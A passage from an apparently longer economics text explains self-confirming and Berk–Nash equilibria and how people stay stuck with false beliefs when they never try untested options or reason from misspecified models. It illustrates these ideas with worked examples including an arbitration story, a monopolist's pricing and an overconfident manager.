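In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution concept of game theory, each player's strategy is a best reply to what the others actually do and to what they would do in situations that don't arise. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) distinguish it from self-confirming equilibrium using the *path of play*, meaning the situations that actually arise. Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs both on and off the path, while self-confirming equilibrium requires them only on the path. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming, because correct beliefs are confirmed, but a self-confirming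 equilibrium is often not a Nash equilibrium.

Economists have often defended Nash equilibrium as the state that people reach once experience has taught them how others behave. Battigalli (2026), in *Non-Nash Probabilistic Equilibria*, a set of lecture slides, uses a small game to show what is wrong with this defence. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's:

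| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays safe | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Row plays risky | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Column does better by playing right, whatever Row does, but Row does not know Column's payoffs. After each round, Row sees only their own payoff. The risky action is worth it for Row if Column plays right with probability above two thirds.

If Row is confident enough to play risky, they receive 3, infer that Column played right, and become even more confident. The two players settle on the only Nash equilibrium. If Row is afraid that Column will play left, they play safe and receive 2 whatever Column plays, so they learn nothing about Column and are just as afraid in the next round. This can repeat forever without a payoff surprising either player, and Row receives 1 less per round than in the Nash equilibrium.

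### Two partners and an arbitrator

With three or more players, two can disagree about a third, which makes another kind of error possible. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) discusses a game of this form that Fudenberg had devised with David Kreps. A story about two business partners has the same structure.

Ana and Ben each earn 1 from their business. Ana can end the partnership by going to an arbitrator, and if she does not, Ben can. The arbitrator, who cannot tell which partner started the dispute, will award 3 to one and nothing to the other. Ana thinks the arbitrator would side with Ben, and Ben thinks the arbitrator would side with Ana, so each prefers to stay in the partnership. Since neither goes to the arbitrator, neither learns how the arbitrator would rule, and their incompatible beliefs can last as long as the business does.

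This peace cannot be a Nash equilibrium. Let p be the probability that the arbitrator would side with Ana. In a Nash equilibrium both partners know p. Ana keeps the peace only if going to the arbitrator would bring her no more than 1, and the same holds for Ben:

3p ≤ 1 and 3(1 − p) ≤ 1

The first condition requires p to be at most 1/3, and the second requires it to be at least 2/3. No value of p satisfies both, so if neither partner goes to the arbitrator, at least one of them is wrong about p and would go if they knew its true value.

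An arbitrator who can see who started the dispute might rule against that person. Ana and Ben would then each be right to expect to lose a dispute they started, and the peace would be a Nash equilibrium.

Dekel and colleagues also define *rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium*, in which players know one another's payoffs and use them to predict moves they have never seen. If the partners know that the arbitrator prefers to side with Ana regardless of who began the dispute, Ana will go to the arbitrator at once. But suppose they know that the arbitrator wants to rule against whoever started it and would have to guess who that was. Ana may think the arbitrator would suspect her, while Ben thinks the arbitrator would suspect him. Both beliefs are consistent with what the arbitrator wants, so the partners can still keep the peace.

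Knowing what others want removes some false beliefs about unseen moves, but not all. Knowing what Column wants would be enough to correct Row's false belief, because Row could then work out that Column always plays right.

### When the two concepts coincide

Self-confirming outcomes must be Nash outcomes if players observe everything relevant. This is clearest in a game where all players move at once and then see what everyone did. No part of any player's strategy is off the path of play, so a belief that fits the observations is correct.

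In games where people move in turn, some moves stay unobserved, so the result needs more assumptions. It holds if each player acts on a single belief about the others, regards their choices as independent, and can always tell who has departed from the expected course of play. The last assumption fails in the arbitration story. Levine and Fudenberg also claimed a theorem based on another condition, which they called consistency. Kamada (2010) disproved it with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* and proved a version with a stricter condition.

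Battigalli's slides give a theorem for players who may see very little. The self-confirming and Nash equilibria are the same if, for every player, what they observe reveals their own payoff and what they can learn about the others does not depend on their own action.

For each player, the proof sorts the others' possible actions into groups that the player's observations distinguish. A confirmed belief gives each group its true probability. The second condition ensures that the groups are the same whatever action the player takes, and the first ensures that the player's payoff from any action depends only on the group. A player with a confirmed belief therefore knows the expected payoff of every action, including untried ones.

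The gambler meets the first condition but not the second, because a bet on green or black shows only whether that color came up. The employer is in a similar position, because only hiring an applicant shows how well they perform.

Battigalli illustrates the theorem with a market of three firms. Each firm makes zero, one or two units at a cost of 2 per unit, and the price is 6 minus the total number of units. Suppose two firms make one unit each and the third makes nothing. The price is 4, and the two active firms earn 2 each. If the third firm made one unit, the price would fall to 3 and the firm would earn 1.

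Suppose that the third firm observes only its own profit, which is zero as long as it makes nothing. Its managers may believe that the others make two units each, so that producing one unit themselves would lower the price to 1 and lose money. They therefore stay out, and their zero profit is consistent with this belief. If they could see the market price instead, they would see that it is 4, infer that the others make two units in total, and enter. A public price corrects the false belief because the firm can observe it without first risking a loss.

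### Superstitions that cost nothing to keep

In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) call an objectively false belief a "superstition". The interesting superstitions, they say, concern things that people rarely or never try. Such a belief can lead a government to adopt a bad policy or reject a good one. They argue that adopting a bad policy is the easier error to correct.

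In their example of a bad policy, a ruler taxes corn. A peasant can eat the seed, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 4. The ruler takes one unit in peacetime and all four in wartime, and there is war half the time. Planting is worthwhile because the peasant can expect to keep 1.5. An economist notices that the high tax brings in four units and the low tax only one, and advises the ruler to charge the high tax every year. Once peasants learn of the change, they eat their seed, and revenue falls to zero. (The example illustrates the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship observed under one policy may not survive a change of policy.) The advice was wrong, but the ruler followed it and can see the result.

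In the opposite case, an international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to foreign investors, for example through patents. An investor has two units to place. Under a monopoly, each unit earns 1 for the country and 2 for the investor. Under competition, each unit earns 3 for the country and 1 for the investor, which raises the total from 3 to 4.

The agency has both countries grant monopolies, and the investor normally puts one unit in each. In one round out of ten, one government refuses to grant a monopoly, and the investor puts both units in the other country. The agency's economists then compare the results by country. Countries with a monopoly have a total return of 3, or occasionally 6, and average about 3.2, while those without one return zero, so monopolies appear to be essential. (Fudenberg and Levine give the average as 3.3 because they weight the two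 results by rounds rather than by countries.)

But if neither country granted a monopoly, the investor would have nowhere better to go, so investment would continue and each country's total return would be 4. The agency never sees this outcome because the two governments never refuse a monopoly in the same round.

The agency's mistake is harder to notice than the gambler's. Its economists have data on countries with and without monopolies and compare them accurately, but they are wrong about what would happen if both countries changed together. Even if the governments refused independently, each with a probability of 10%, both would refuse in only one round out of a hundred. Such accidents can eventually reveal the truth, but the agency might wait a long time and would then have to realise that the rare case matters more than all the others. It could reach the right answer much sooner by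 asking whether an investor would turn down a return of 1 in favour of nothing.

### How patience helps, and where it stops

A gambler who cares only about the next bet has no reason to try black, because they expect it to cost them about 8 cents. A gambler who plans to keep betting does have a reason to try it, because the result could improve their later choices.

One successful bet on black would raise the expected number of black balls from 27.5 to 37, which is more than the 35 green ones. The gambler would then switch to black and expect to gain about 2 cents on every later bet. Before the trial, they think it has a 31% chance of winning, so its expected benefit is about 0.7 cents per later bet. The trial therefore pays for itself if at least thirteen more bets follow, even if the gambler learns nothing further from them.

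The trial may still fail, because black's true chance of winning is one half and so half of all gamblers who try it once will lose. Losing the first trial makes each later experiment less attractive, since it lowers the expected number of black balls to about 23, and a win on a second trial would raise it only to about 34, just short of green.

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild modeled a shopkeeper who can charge either of two prices but does not know how demand depends on price. He showed that even a shopkeeper who follows the best possible plan of experiments may settle permanently on the less profitable price.

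Battigalli and Lanzani give a simple example with the same outcome. A safe action always pays 2, and a risky one pays either 3 or 0. Under the pessimistic hypothesis, the risky action pays 3 half the time, for an average of 1.5. Under the optimistic hypothesis, it pays 3 five times in six, for an average of 2.5. Choosing the safe action gives no evidence about which hypothesis is true, so a learner who chooses it once will keep choosing it.

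Suppose that the optimistic hypothesis is true and the learner initially gives the pessimistic one a probability of 0.4. The risky action then has an expected payoff of 2.1, so the learner tries it. Each payoff of 0 multiplies the odds on the pessimistic hypothesis by 3, and each payoff of 3 multiplies them by 3/5. An impatient learner gives up the risky action once these odds pass 1 to 1. They start at 2 to 3, so a 0 in the first round is enough, and this happens one time in six. Later runs of bad luck can have the same effect, and in total about four impatient learners in ten end up with the worse action permanently.

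More patient learners keep trying for longer. Suppose a learner stops only when the probability of the pessimistic hypothesis passes 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the optimistic hypothesis is true, the odds on the pessimistic one stay on average at their starting value of 2/3, so they can pass 4 in at most (2/3)/4 of all cases, or one in six. Greater patience would lower this limit further, but if the learner values the future even slightly less than the present, a long enough run of bad luck would make them stop.

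If the pessimistic hypothesis were true, a learner who never gave up would lose 0.5 per round forever. The learner has to weigh that risk against the risk of giving up wrongly. The best plan accepts some chance of a permanent mistake, so making one is not a failure of reasoning.

Battigalli and Lanzani also prove that learning of this kind almost always ends in a self-confirming equilibrium. They assume that the learner gives the truth a positive probability and that only one action is best given the learner's final beliefs. Given their current beliefs, learners can never expect their probabilities to rise or fall on average, and a quantity between 0 and 1 with this property must eventually settle. Once the probabilities have settled, the learner's current action provides no new information. The learner can then be choosing it only for its immediate payoff, so it must be the best action given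 the final beliefs. This argument applies to one person facing a fixed environment. When several people learn about one another at the same time, their behaviour may never settle.

Fudenberg and Levine report that sufficiently patient players in a game experiment enough to learn what happens one step off the path of play, and that this rules out non-Nash outcomes. Fudenberg and Kreps obtained a similar result for players who keep trying other actions by a fixed rule, whether or not they have a good reason to. But false beliefs about what happens two or more steps off the path can persist however patient the players are.

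Suppose that staff at a firm almost never complain about their managers, and that managers believe head office would dismiss anyone who ignored a complaint, although it would do nothing. A patient employee may complain once to see what the manager does, since the answer will be useful for years. A manager may receive only one complaint in a career, so ignoring it would be a risky way to learn something the manager will probably never need again. Employees therefore learn how managers respond to complaints, but managers never learn that head office would do nothing if they ignored one.

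### Aversion to unknown risks

All these learners treat an uncertain chance of winning as if it were its average. Many people instead prefer known chances to unknown ones, a preference economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* that ambiguity aversion discourages experimentation and makes people more likely to get stuck in what they call "certainty traps".

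The reason is that an action can teach people something only if they are unsure how it will turn out, and they dislike that uncertainty. An earlier version of the paper by Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017) includes an example with another urn. A gambler knows that one third of the balls are black. The share of yellow balls may be zero, one third or two thirds, and the gambler considers each equally likely. Any remaining balls are green, but in this version the gambler can bet only on black or yellow.

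Yellow has an average chance of one third, the same as black, so a gambler who is neutral about ambiguity expects to lose nothing by trying yellow and may learn something. If the bet wins, yellow's chance of winning the next one rises to 5/9, and the gambler keeps betting on yellow and learns its true share. If the bet loses, the chance falls to 2/9, and an impatient gambler returns to black. When yellow's true share is two thirds, the impatient gambler therefore has a two-in-three chance of finding that yellow is the better colour. A gambler who dislikes ambiguity bets on black from the start, which reveals nothing about yellow, and so has no chance of finding this out.

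*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) proves as its main theorem that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as people become more averse to ambiguity. Someone who keeps doing the same thing eventually learns its risks, but the risks of the alternatives remain unknown, so the alternatives look worse the more the person dislikes ambiguity.

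In one example, a player can take a sure payment of, say, 1.25, or guess whether an opponent will choose heads or tails in one of two games. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a right guess and 1 for a wrong one, and the high-stakes game pays 4 or 0.

A player who is neutral about ambiguity always thinks that one of the two guesses has at least an even chance. The high-stakes game then seems to be worth at least 2, so the player never takes the sure payment. This player doesn't stay in the low-stakes game either, because they would learn from playing it that it pays only 1.5 on average. A player who is moderately averse to ambiguity may stay there, since they now know that average and either guess in the high-stakes game might turn out badly. An extremely averse player judges each option by its worst possible average, which is 1.25 for the sure payment, 1 for the low-stakes game and 0 for the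 high-stakes game. This player takes the payment every time and learns nothing about either game.

The example assumes that players cannot choose their guesses at random. In the high-stakes game, a player who tossed a fair coin to choose heads or tails would win half the time whatever the opponent did, and so earn 2 on average with no ambiguity. The theorem is more persuasive for choices without this protection, such as taking up a new career or moving to another country.

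### A learning trap in the laboratory

The psychologists Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis looked for stable false beliefs of this kind in *The Limits of Learning* (2018). Participants saw cartoon bees that differed in several features and decided whether to approach each one. Approaching a bee earned a reward if it was friendly and led to a loss if it was dangerous. If participants avoided a bee, they did not find out which kind it was.

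In Rich and Gureckis's task, a bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features. Many people settled on a simpler rule and avoided every bee that had one of the features, including harmless ones. Because they never approached these bees, they never saw the evidence against their rule. People who learned whether each bee was dangerous, even the ones they avoided, made this mistake less often. Rich and Gureckis tried several changes to the task that they expected to help, but people kept making the same mistake.

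The gambler knows that black might be the better colour and has not checked, whereas these participants seem to have stopped paying attention to the second feature, so they no longer considered that it might matter. This trap is harder to escape, because even a patient learner has no reason to test an alternative they have not thought of.

Dekel and colleagues suggest that experiments could also test whether people work out how others would behave in situations they have never seen, or simply learn from what happens. Behaviour should settle in some self-confirming equilibrium if people know nothing about one another's payoffs, and in one of the narrower set of rationalizable self-confirming equilibria if they do know them.

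### Readers as gamblers

A newspaper a reader never opens is like a colour the gambler never bets on. In both cases, the person's choice determines what data they see, and a false belief about the unused option can be consistent with all of it. Broockman and Kalla's payments to Fox viewers worked like a forced experiment with an option the viewers would not have chosen.

A reader's choice of newspaper, however, does not change whether the reservoir contains lead, just as a gambler's bets do not change what is in the urn. The reader is therefore closer to the gambler than to the ruler or the agency, whose policies change how peasants and investors behave. A reader who consults a second source learns about the same reservoir, while a government that tries a new policy may be dealing with people who have already changed their behaviour in response. The comparison with the gambler is less exact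 when an algorithm selects stories based on the reader's past clicks. The facts still stay the same, but each choice affects which reports will be available later.

Readers can also experiment more easily than most of the learners in these models. The employer has to pay wages to find out about applicants from school X, whereas a reader can look at another newspaper in a few minutes. However, a gambler who bets on the wrong colour earns less money, while a reader who is wrong about a distant event may never suffer for it, so even a little effort can be enough to stop the reader from looking.

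The most important difference is in what an experiment reveals. A gambler who wins a bet on black knows that the ball was black, but someone who reads in a newspaper that there is lead in the water still has to decide whether to believe it. For a reader who distrusts the newspaper completely, opening it is as uninformative as the safe action is for Row, and more experiments will not help until the reader has an independent way to check its reports. Self-confirming equilibrium explains how people who interpret their data correctly can go wrong by not experimenting, but it does not explain the two juries in the case of the senator's suits, who heard the same words.

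The concept also assumes that a learner's beliefs fit whatever they observe. The gambler's hypotheses include the true contents of the urn, and players can understand a game correctly while being mistaken about moves that nobody makes. Because they never see those moves, they can also be wrong about the mix of types among their opponents. Esponda and Pouzo contrast this with learners none of whose hypotheses is true. Such learners may have to explain even the data they observe with a false theory, and the corresponding stable state is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

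## When the true history is outside the learner's model

The gambler could find out what is in the urn by betting differently, but a learner with a *misspecified model* can't find the truth this way, because none of the hypotheses they consider is true. Some people end up with such a model because of a bias they are unaware of, such as overconfidence. Others simplify on purpose because the real situation is too complicated to describe. In either case, their beliefs may still settle. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out where beliefs settle when learners have no influence on their data.

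### Berk's theorem

Berk's result uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly a hypothesis fits the data. If Q gives the true probabilities of the possible observations y, and Q_θ the probabilities according to hypothesis θ, then

KL(Q ‖ Q_θ) = Σ Q(y) × log[Q(y) / Q_θ(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible observations. This is the average amount that one observation adds to the logarithm of the odds on the truth against θ. It is zero if the hypothesis gives exactly the true probabilities and positive otherwise. Berk proved that a Bayesian learner's probability concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, even if that divergence is not zero.

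Suppose that a coin is fair, but a learner thinks that its chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.6. With natural logarithms, the divergences are

KL(0.5 ‖ 0.3) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087

KL(0.5 ‖ 0.6) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

The difference is about 0.067 per toss. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds on 0.6 have grown by a factor of e^6.7, or roughly 800. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, the factor is about 630,000, and the learner is almost certain of a false hypothesis.

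The hypothesis that fits the data best can be numerically farther from the truth than another. If a coin lands heads 10% of the time and the learner's only hypotheses are 1% and 25%, the learner comes to believe 25%, even though 1% is closer. The 1% hypothesis predicts tails better, but it gives heads such a low probability that it fits the flips worse overall.

Two false hypotheses can also fit equally well. Esponda and Pouzo describe Berk's example, in which the coin is fair and the learner considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Each head triples the odds on 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. A lead of eight either way is typical after 100 tosses and gives odds of 6,561 to 1. This learner is usually very confident in one of the two hypotheses but never stops switching between them.

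### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Most learners also affect their data through what they do. Esponda and Pouzo extended Berk's result to them in 2016 with the concept of *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. In the simplest version, an action a and a belief μ form such an equilibrium if

- a has the highest expected payoff according to μ, and
- μ gives positive probability only to hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the data that a produces.

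Berk–Nash equilibrium differs from self-confirming equilibrium in its second condition. Self-confirming equilibrium requires a divergence of zero, but in a Berk–Nash equilibrium the best available hypothesis may still fit badly, and a learner who checked the fit could notice.

In Esponda and Pouzo's example, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. These averages lie on a straight line that starts at 42 units and falls by 4 for each unit of price. The monopolist correctly assumes a straight line, but considers only lines that start between 33 and 40 and fall by 3 to 3.5.

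After a long time at the low price, the best-fitting line starts at 40 sales and falls by 3 for each unit increase in price. It correctly predicts 34 sales at the low price, and it predicts 10 at the high price, which would bring in 100. The monopolist therefore raises the price, but sells only 2 units. To explain this, they adopt a steeper line. The low price looks better on every such line, so they go back to it.

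No single price is an equilibrium here, and the monopolist never stops switching. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges the high price of 10 in one period out of 36. The best-fitting line then predicts 33.3 sales at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, so both prices seem to earn the same. But sales at the high price average nearly 5 units below the prediction. Anyone who kept separate records for the two prices would see the discrepancy.

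### A manager who overrates their own ability

A misspecified model can also lead to a belief that fits the data perfectly. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies people who are certain that they are more capable than they really are and who use their results to learn about something else, such as how good their colleagues are.

Suppose a manager's ability is 10 and the team's is 20. The manager decides how much freedom to give the team. The right amount equals the team's ability, and each unit too much or too little costs 0.8 units of output:

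output = manager's ability + team's ability − 0.8 × |freedom − team's ability|

The best possible output is therefore 30, with some random variation from week to week. The manager starts with the right estimate of the team's ability, but is sure that their own ability is 12. Suppose the manager changes the team's freedom only occasionally. Each time, they look at a long run of results, work out what team ability would explain the average, and adjust the freedom to match.

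| Stage | Believed team ability, and freedom given | Expected output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 29.1 |
| 3 | 17.9 | 29.9 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 24.8 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Limit | 10.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

The manager expects an output of 32 and gets 30. Since they never doubt their own ability, they conclude that the team is weaker than they thought and give it less freedom. That lowers output, and the manager blames the team for this as well. The process ends when the manager thinks the team is half as good as it is. Output then matches what the manager expects, so they have no reason to change their mind.

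The manager overrates themselves by 2 and ends up losing 8 units of output a week. If company rules had fixed the team's freedom at 20, the manager's estimate of the team's ability would have settled at 18.9, and output would have stayed at 30. Heidhues and colleagues call this kind of learning self-defeating, because being able to act on what one has learned makes both the belief and the results worse.

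The error also provably grows with the loss from a wrong decision. If each unit of misplaced freedom lowered output by 0.5 instead of 0.8, the manager would settle on a team ability of 16. At 0.9, the manager would conclude that the team had no ability, and output would fall to 12. The manager becomes less accurate as accuracy matters more, because a more damaging mistake lowers output further and the manager needs an even gloomier view of the team to explain it.

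Underconfidence does much less damage. A manager who thinks their ability is 8 is surprised by an output of 30, concludes that the team is excellent and gives it too much freedom. Output then falls a little, which corrects this optimism about the team. The manager settles on an estimate of 21.1 for the team's ability and loses only 0.9 units a week.

The false belief is also harmless if the right action depends only on the combined ability of manager and team. A manager who overrates themselves by 2 and underrates the team by 2 has the right total, so they make the right choice. The employer who never hires from school X stays mistaken because they can't tell two hypotheses apart. The manager can't either, but here the mistake has no consequences because both hypotheses give the same total and so lead to the same choice.

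The model takes the manager's overconfidence as given. Galindo (2023), in *Learning with Misspecified Models*, ran a laboratory experiment to find out why such beliefs persist. Participants' results depended on their choices, their ability and an unknown outside factor. Galindo compared three explanations: a wrong initial belief that people never question, a learning trap that even people who update correctly can fall into, and biased updating, in which people credit successes to their ability and blame failures on the outside factor.

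Some participants fell into traps, but biased updating best explained how most participants behaved. A smaller group behaved like the manager or like people who would switch to another fixed belief given enough evidence, and very few updated as Bayesians would. The bias was just as common when participants judged a stranger and knew only that person's gender and nationality, so vanity cannot be the whole explanation. Galindo suggests that people who found they had underestimated the stranger then overcompensated.

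This finding changes the likely origin of the manager's problem more than its outcome. Heidhues and colleagues also analyse a manager who starts out unsure of their ability but overestimates their contribution. That manager becomes overconfident through experience and ends up with the same false belief about the team.

### Where learning can come to rest

Learners can settle at some Berk–Nash equilibria but not others. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove that an action can last only if it is best under every belief about the best-fitting hypotheses, not just under one such belief. They call such an action a *uniform* Berk–Nash equilibrium.

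The fair coin with hypotheses 0.25 and 0.75 shows why. Suppose the learner wins 1 for each correct guess. Always guessing heads is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, since 0.75 is one of the best-fitting hypotheses and heads is the right guess if that hypothesis is true. But the learner's confidence keeps moving between the two hypotheses, and they guess tails whenever 0.25 is ahead. Now suppose they can also decline to guess and receive 0.8. A guess never seems worth more than 0.75, so declining is best whichever hypothesis is ahead, and the learner can keep declining forever.

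Fudenberg and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If an action is strictly better than all others under every best-fitting hypothesis, then suitable starting beliefs can bring the probability that the learner settles on it arbitrarily close to 1. Both results hold for patient and impatient learners.

Their condition treats all the best-fitting hypotheses alike. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) shows that when hypotheses form a continuum, Bayesian learning favours some over others that fit equally well. In Jin's example, a worker's career has stalled. One explanation is that the worker has no ability, in which case their circumstances make no difference. The other is that the worker has ability but bad circumstances exactly cancel it out.

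After n observations, the hypotheses that still fit are those within about 1/√n of a perfect fit. The first explanation needs only one quantity, ability, to be close to a particular value, so the share of hypotheses near it that still fit shrinks like 1/√n. The second needs both ability and circumstances to be close to particular values, so its share shrinks like 1/n. The odds on the first explanation therefore grow like √n, so a hundred times as much data makes them ten times as high. The worker comes to blame themselves, even if the circumstances are at fault.

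The odds between any two perfectly fitting hypotheses still never change, as the likelihood ratio requires, but the number of near neighbours each explanation has left does change. Jin's result gives a precise sense in which Bayesian learners prefer simple explanations without being told to. It also means this preference can mislead them.

Whether the learner's model includes the truth matters less than it seems. Jin's example works even if the worker's model does include it. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) proves a theorem that also holds for correct models. The theorem covers learners who choose from a continuous range of actions and must estimate a straight-line relationship, such as a firm that sets a price and estimates demand. If such a learner starts close to certain kinds of false equilibrium, the false belief can persist under every optimal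 plan, including plans with deliberate experiments.

### Why the misfit goes unnoticed

The monopolist could discover the mistake by looking at the sales records. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) explains why people in this position may not look. People pay attention to data that seem useful given their theory, and the data that would refute the theory often seem irrelevant.

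Suppose someone's colds last six days with or without a certain medicine, but they are sure that an untreated cold lasts ten. To find out how well the medicine works, they count the days whenever they take it. They count six and conclude that it saves them four days. They don't bother counting when they go without it, because they think they know the answer. If they had been unsure about untreated colds, they would have counted those too and found out that the medicine was useless.

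Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call an error *attentionally stable* if a person can attend to everything that seems useful under their theory without ever seeing data that overwhelmingly favour the truth. They assume that people can see the results of every option, including the ones they did not choose, and can look up past data at any time. So all the evidence is available to the patient, who doesn't think to use it, whereas the gambler would have to bet on black to learn anything about it.

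Theories that leave something out are especially stable. A shopkeeper who wrongly combines weekday and weekend records will never see that the two differ, whereas one who needlessly separates them will find that they look the same. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues mention Indonesian seaweed farmers who ignored the size of the pods they planted, although they had plenty of data from which to learn that it mattered. Larger errors can also outlast smaller ones. A patient who thinks a medicine is barely worth its price might compare treated and untreated colds carefully, while one who thinks it is very effective has no reason to.

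People sometimes discover an error by accident, because something they track for another reason doesn't match what they expected. Someone who trusts a baldness cure will eventually notice that they are still buying it and still don't need shampoo. A family business that tracks its profits will find out if it has misjudged demand at the price it charges, but not at a price it has never tried. Newcomers can help for the same reason, since they don't yet know what they are supposed to ignore.

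Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel tested whether feedback corrects a wrong way of thinking about a problem. They studied *base-rate neglect*, the tendency to judge a case by its evidence and ignore how common such cases are. In the earlier medical test example, a doctor who ignores how rare the disorder is will think a patient who tests positive is very likely to have it. Feedback should correct this, since most patients who test positive will turn out to be healthy.

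In *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2020), most participants in the main group began by neglecting base rates. They learned slowly and only partially, even with 200 rounds of feedback. A control group that had the same opportunity to learn from feedback but could not make this mistake ended up closer to the right answer. The control group seems to have looked at the results more carefully because its members knew less at the start.

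Esponda and colleagues report that base-rate neglect disappeared when they showed participants a summary of the feedback so far that clearly contradicted their beliefs, and that some of the insight carried over to new problems. The summary contained nothing that participants had not already seen. Part of its effect may come from sparing them the effort of counting, but the control group had to count as well. The results therefore support the idea that people with a ready answer pay too little attention to evidence about it.

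### When a wrong model survives a rival

A learner who notices a poor fit needs another model to switch to. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) asks which wrong models would survive comparison with a rival. (The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2026.) Ba's learner uses one model at a time and keeps track of how probable the data are under that model and under a rival. The learner switches if the data are more probable under the rival by more than a set factor, say 10.

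If the learner's actions have no effect on the data, the data will eventually favour the truth over a misspecified model. When a person believes that a fair coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, each toss adds 0.020 on average to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of a fair coin. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, that ratio is about 700 million, far beyond any reasonable threshold for rejecting the person's model.

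The manager's model can survive, because at its resting point it predicts output as well as the truth does. Suppose that a manager already gives the team a freedom of 10, and that their model has a finite number of hypotheses about the team. One of them, with a prior probability of 0.2, is that the team's ability is 10. This hypothesis gives the data their true probability, so the model as a whole gives them at least 0.2 times that. The ratio in favour of the truth can therefore never exceed

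1 / 0.2 = 5

as long as the manager keeps giving the team the same freedom. With a threshold of 10 they will never switch, however much data they collect. If the prior probability had been 0.05, the ratio could have climbed to 20 and the manager would have abandoned the model.

Ba proves that these are the two conditions that matter in general. A wrong model can survive against every rival only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that the learner has some chance of reaching and staying in, and the learner's prior gives the beliefs in that equilibrium a probability greater than one divided by the threshold. If the first condition fails, even a slight adjustment of the model towards the truth will eventually beat it, however reluctant the learner is to switch. A model that visibly misfits the data can survive only if the learner limits the comparison to a narrow family of rivals, as the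 monopolist would by considering only slightly different lines.

A simple false model can therefore do better than the true one. For example, a learner might start with a correct model that spreads its prior over twenty hypotheses, each with a probability of 0.05, while a rival false model has a single hypothesis that perfectly fits the data from the learner's current action. As the data rule out nineteen of the correct model's hypotheses, the ratio in favour of the false model rises towards 20. Once it passes the threshold of 10, the learner abandons the correct model. Ba applies this to politics, where people who do not fully allow for media bias can replace a more complicated correct view of the world with an extreme two-sided one. In another application, Ba finds that overconfidence is much more robust than underconfidence, which agrees with the calculation for the two managers.

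A model's survival can depend on more than how well it fits the data. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (2020, revised 2025), He and Libgober assume that models spread when the people who hold them earn more. A false belief can help its holder earn more because of how other people respond to it.

Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both understand the market, each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose one firm instead thinks the price is 6 minus half of its own output, whatever its competitor does. By its own theory, its best output is 6. Its competitor knows this, and its own best output is then 3. The price is 3, exactly as the misled firm predicted, and the misled firm earns 18 while its competitor earns 9.

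He and Libgober call this kind of error an "illusion of control" and show that it can invade a population of people with correct models. The advantage depends on whom the firm meets, since two firms that each made 6 units would drive the price to zero. He and Libgober also find wrong models that do badly when few people hold them and well when many do, because changes in the population change the data people learn from. Success is therefore poor evidence that a model is true, even if its predictions have always been right.

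### Assumptions that researchers treat as certain

The manager doesn't know their model is wrong, but researchers often use an assumption they know is not exactly true. For instance, they may use school records to estimate how class size affects test results, and assume that schools assigned pupils to classes at random. Economists call this an *identifying assumption* because researchers can get a definite answer from the data only if they make it.

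Ellis and Spiegler (2025), in *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics*, model a research community that accepts a study if its assumption is plausible enough, and then draws conclusions as if the assumption were exactly true. Their example is an experiment on altruism. The researchers want to measure how generous people really are, but participants also want to look generous to whoever is watching. Each study gives

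result = real generosity + leak × wish to look generous + noise

where the leak is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the experimenters kept participants from feeling observed. The identifying assumption is that the leak is zero.

Suppose real generosity is 5 and the wish to look generous can add as much as 3. If the community accepts studies with leaks spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, the average leak is 0.2 and the results average 5.6 (5 + 0.2 × 3). As studies accumulate, the community becomes completely certain that real generosity is 5.6. Ellis and Spiegler call this "false certitude" and show that it is the usual outcome in most models of interest.

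The community in this example becomes stricter over time. As it grows surer of its estimate, it notices smaller leaks and rejects more studies. But it never demands a leak of exactly zero, so part of the error remains.

In the model, researchers know how large the leak in each study is, but they use this knowledge only to decide whether to accept the study. If they compared studies instead, they would see that those with a leak of 0.1 average 5.3 and those with a leak of 0.3 average 5.9. A straight line through these two points gives the correct value of 5 at a leak of zero. Real researchers can rarely measure a flaw this precisely, but they can often tell which of two studies has more of it, and a trend in the results would be a sign that the assumption matters.

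### Checking a model against the data

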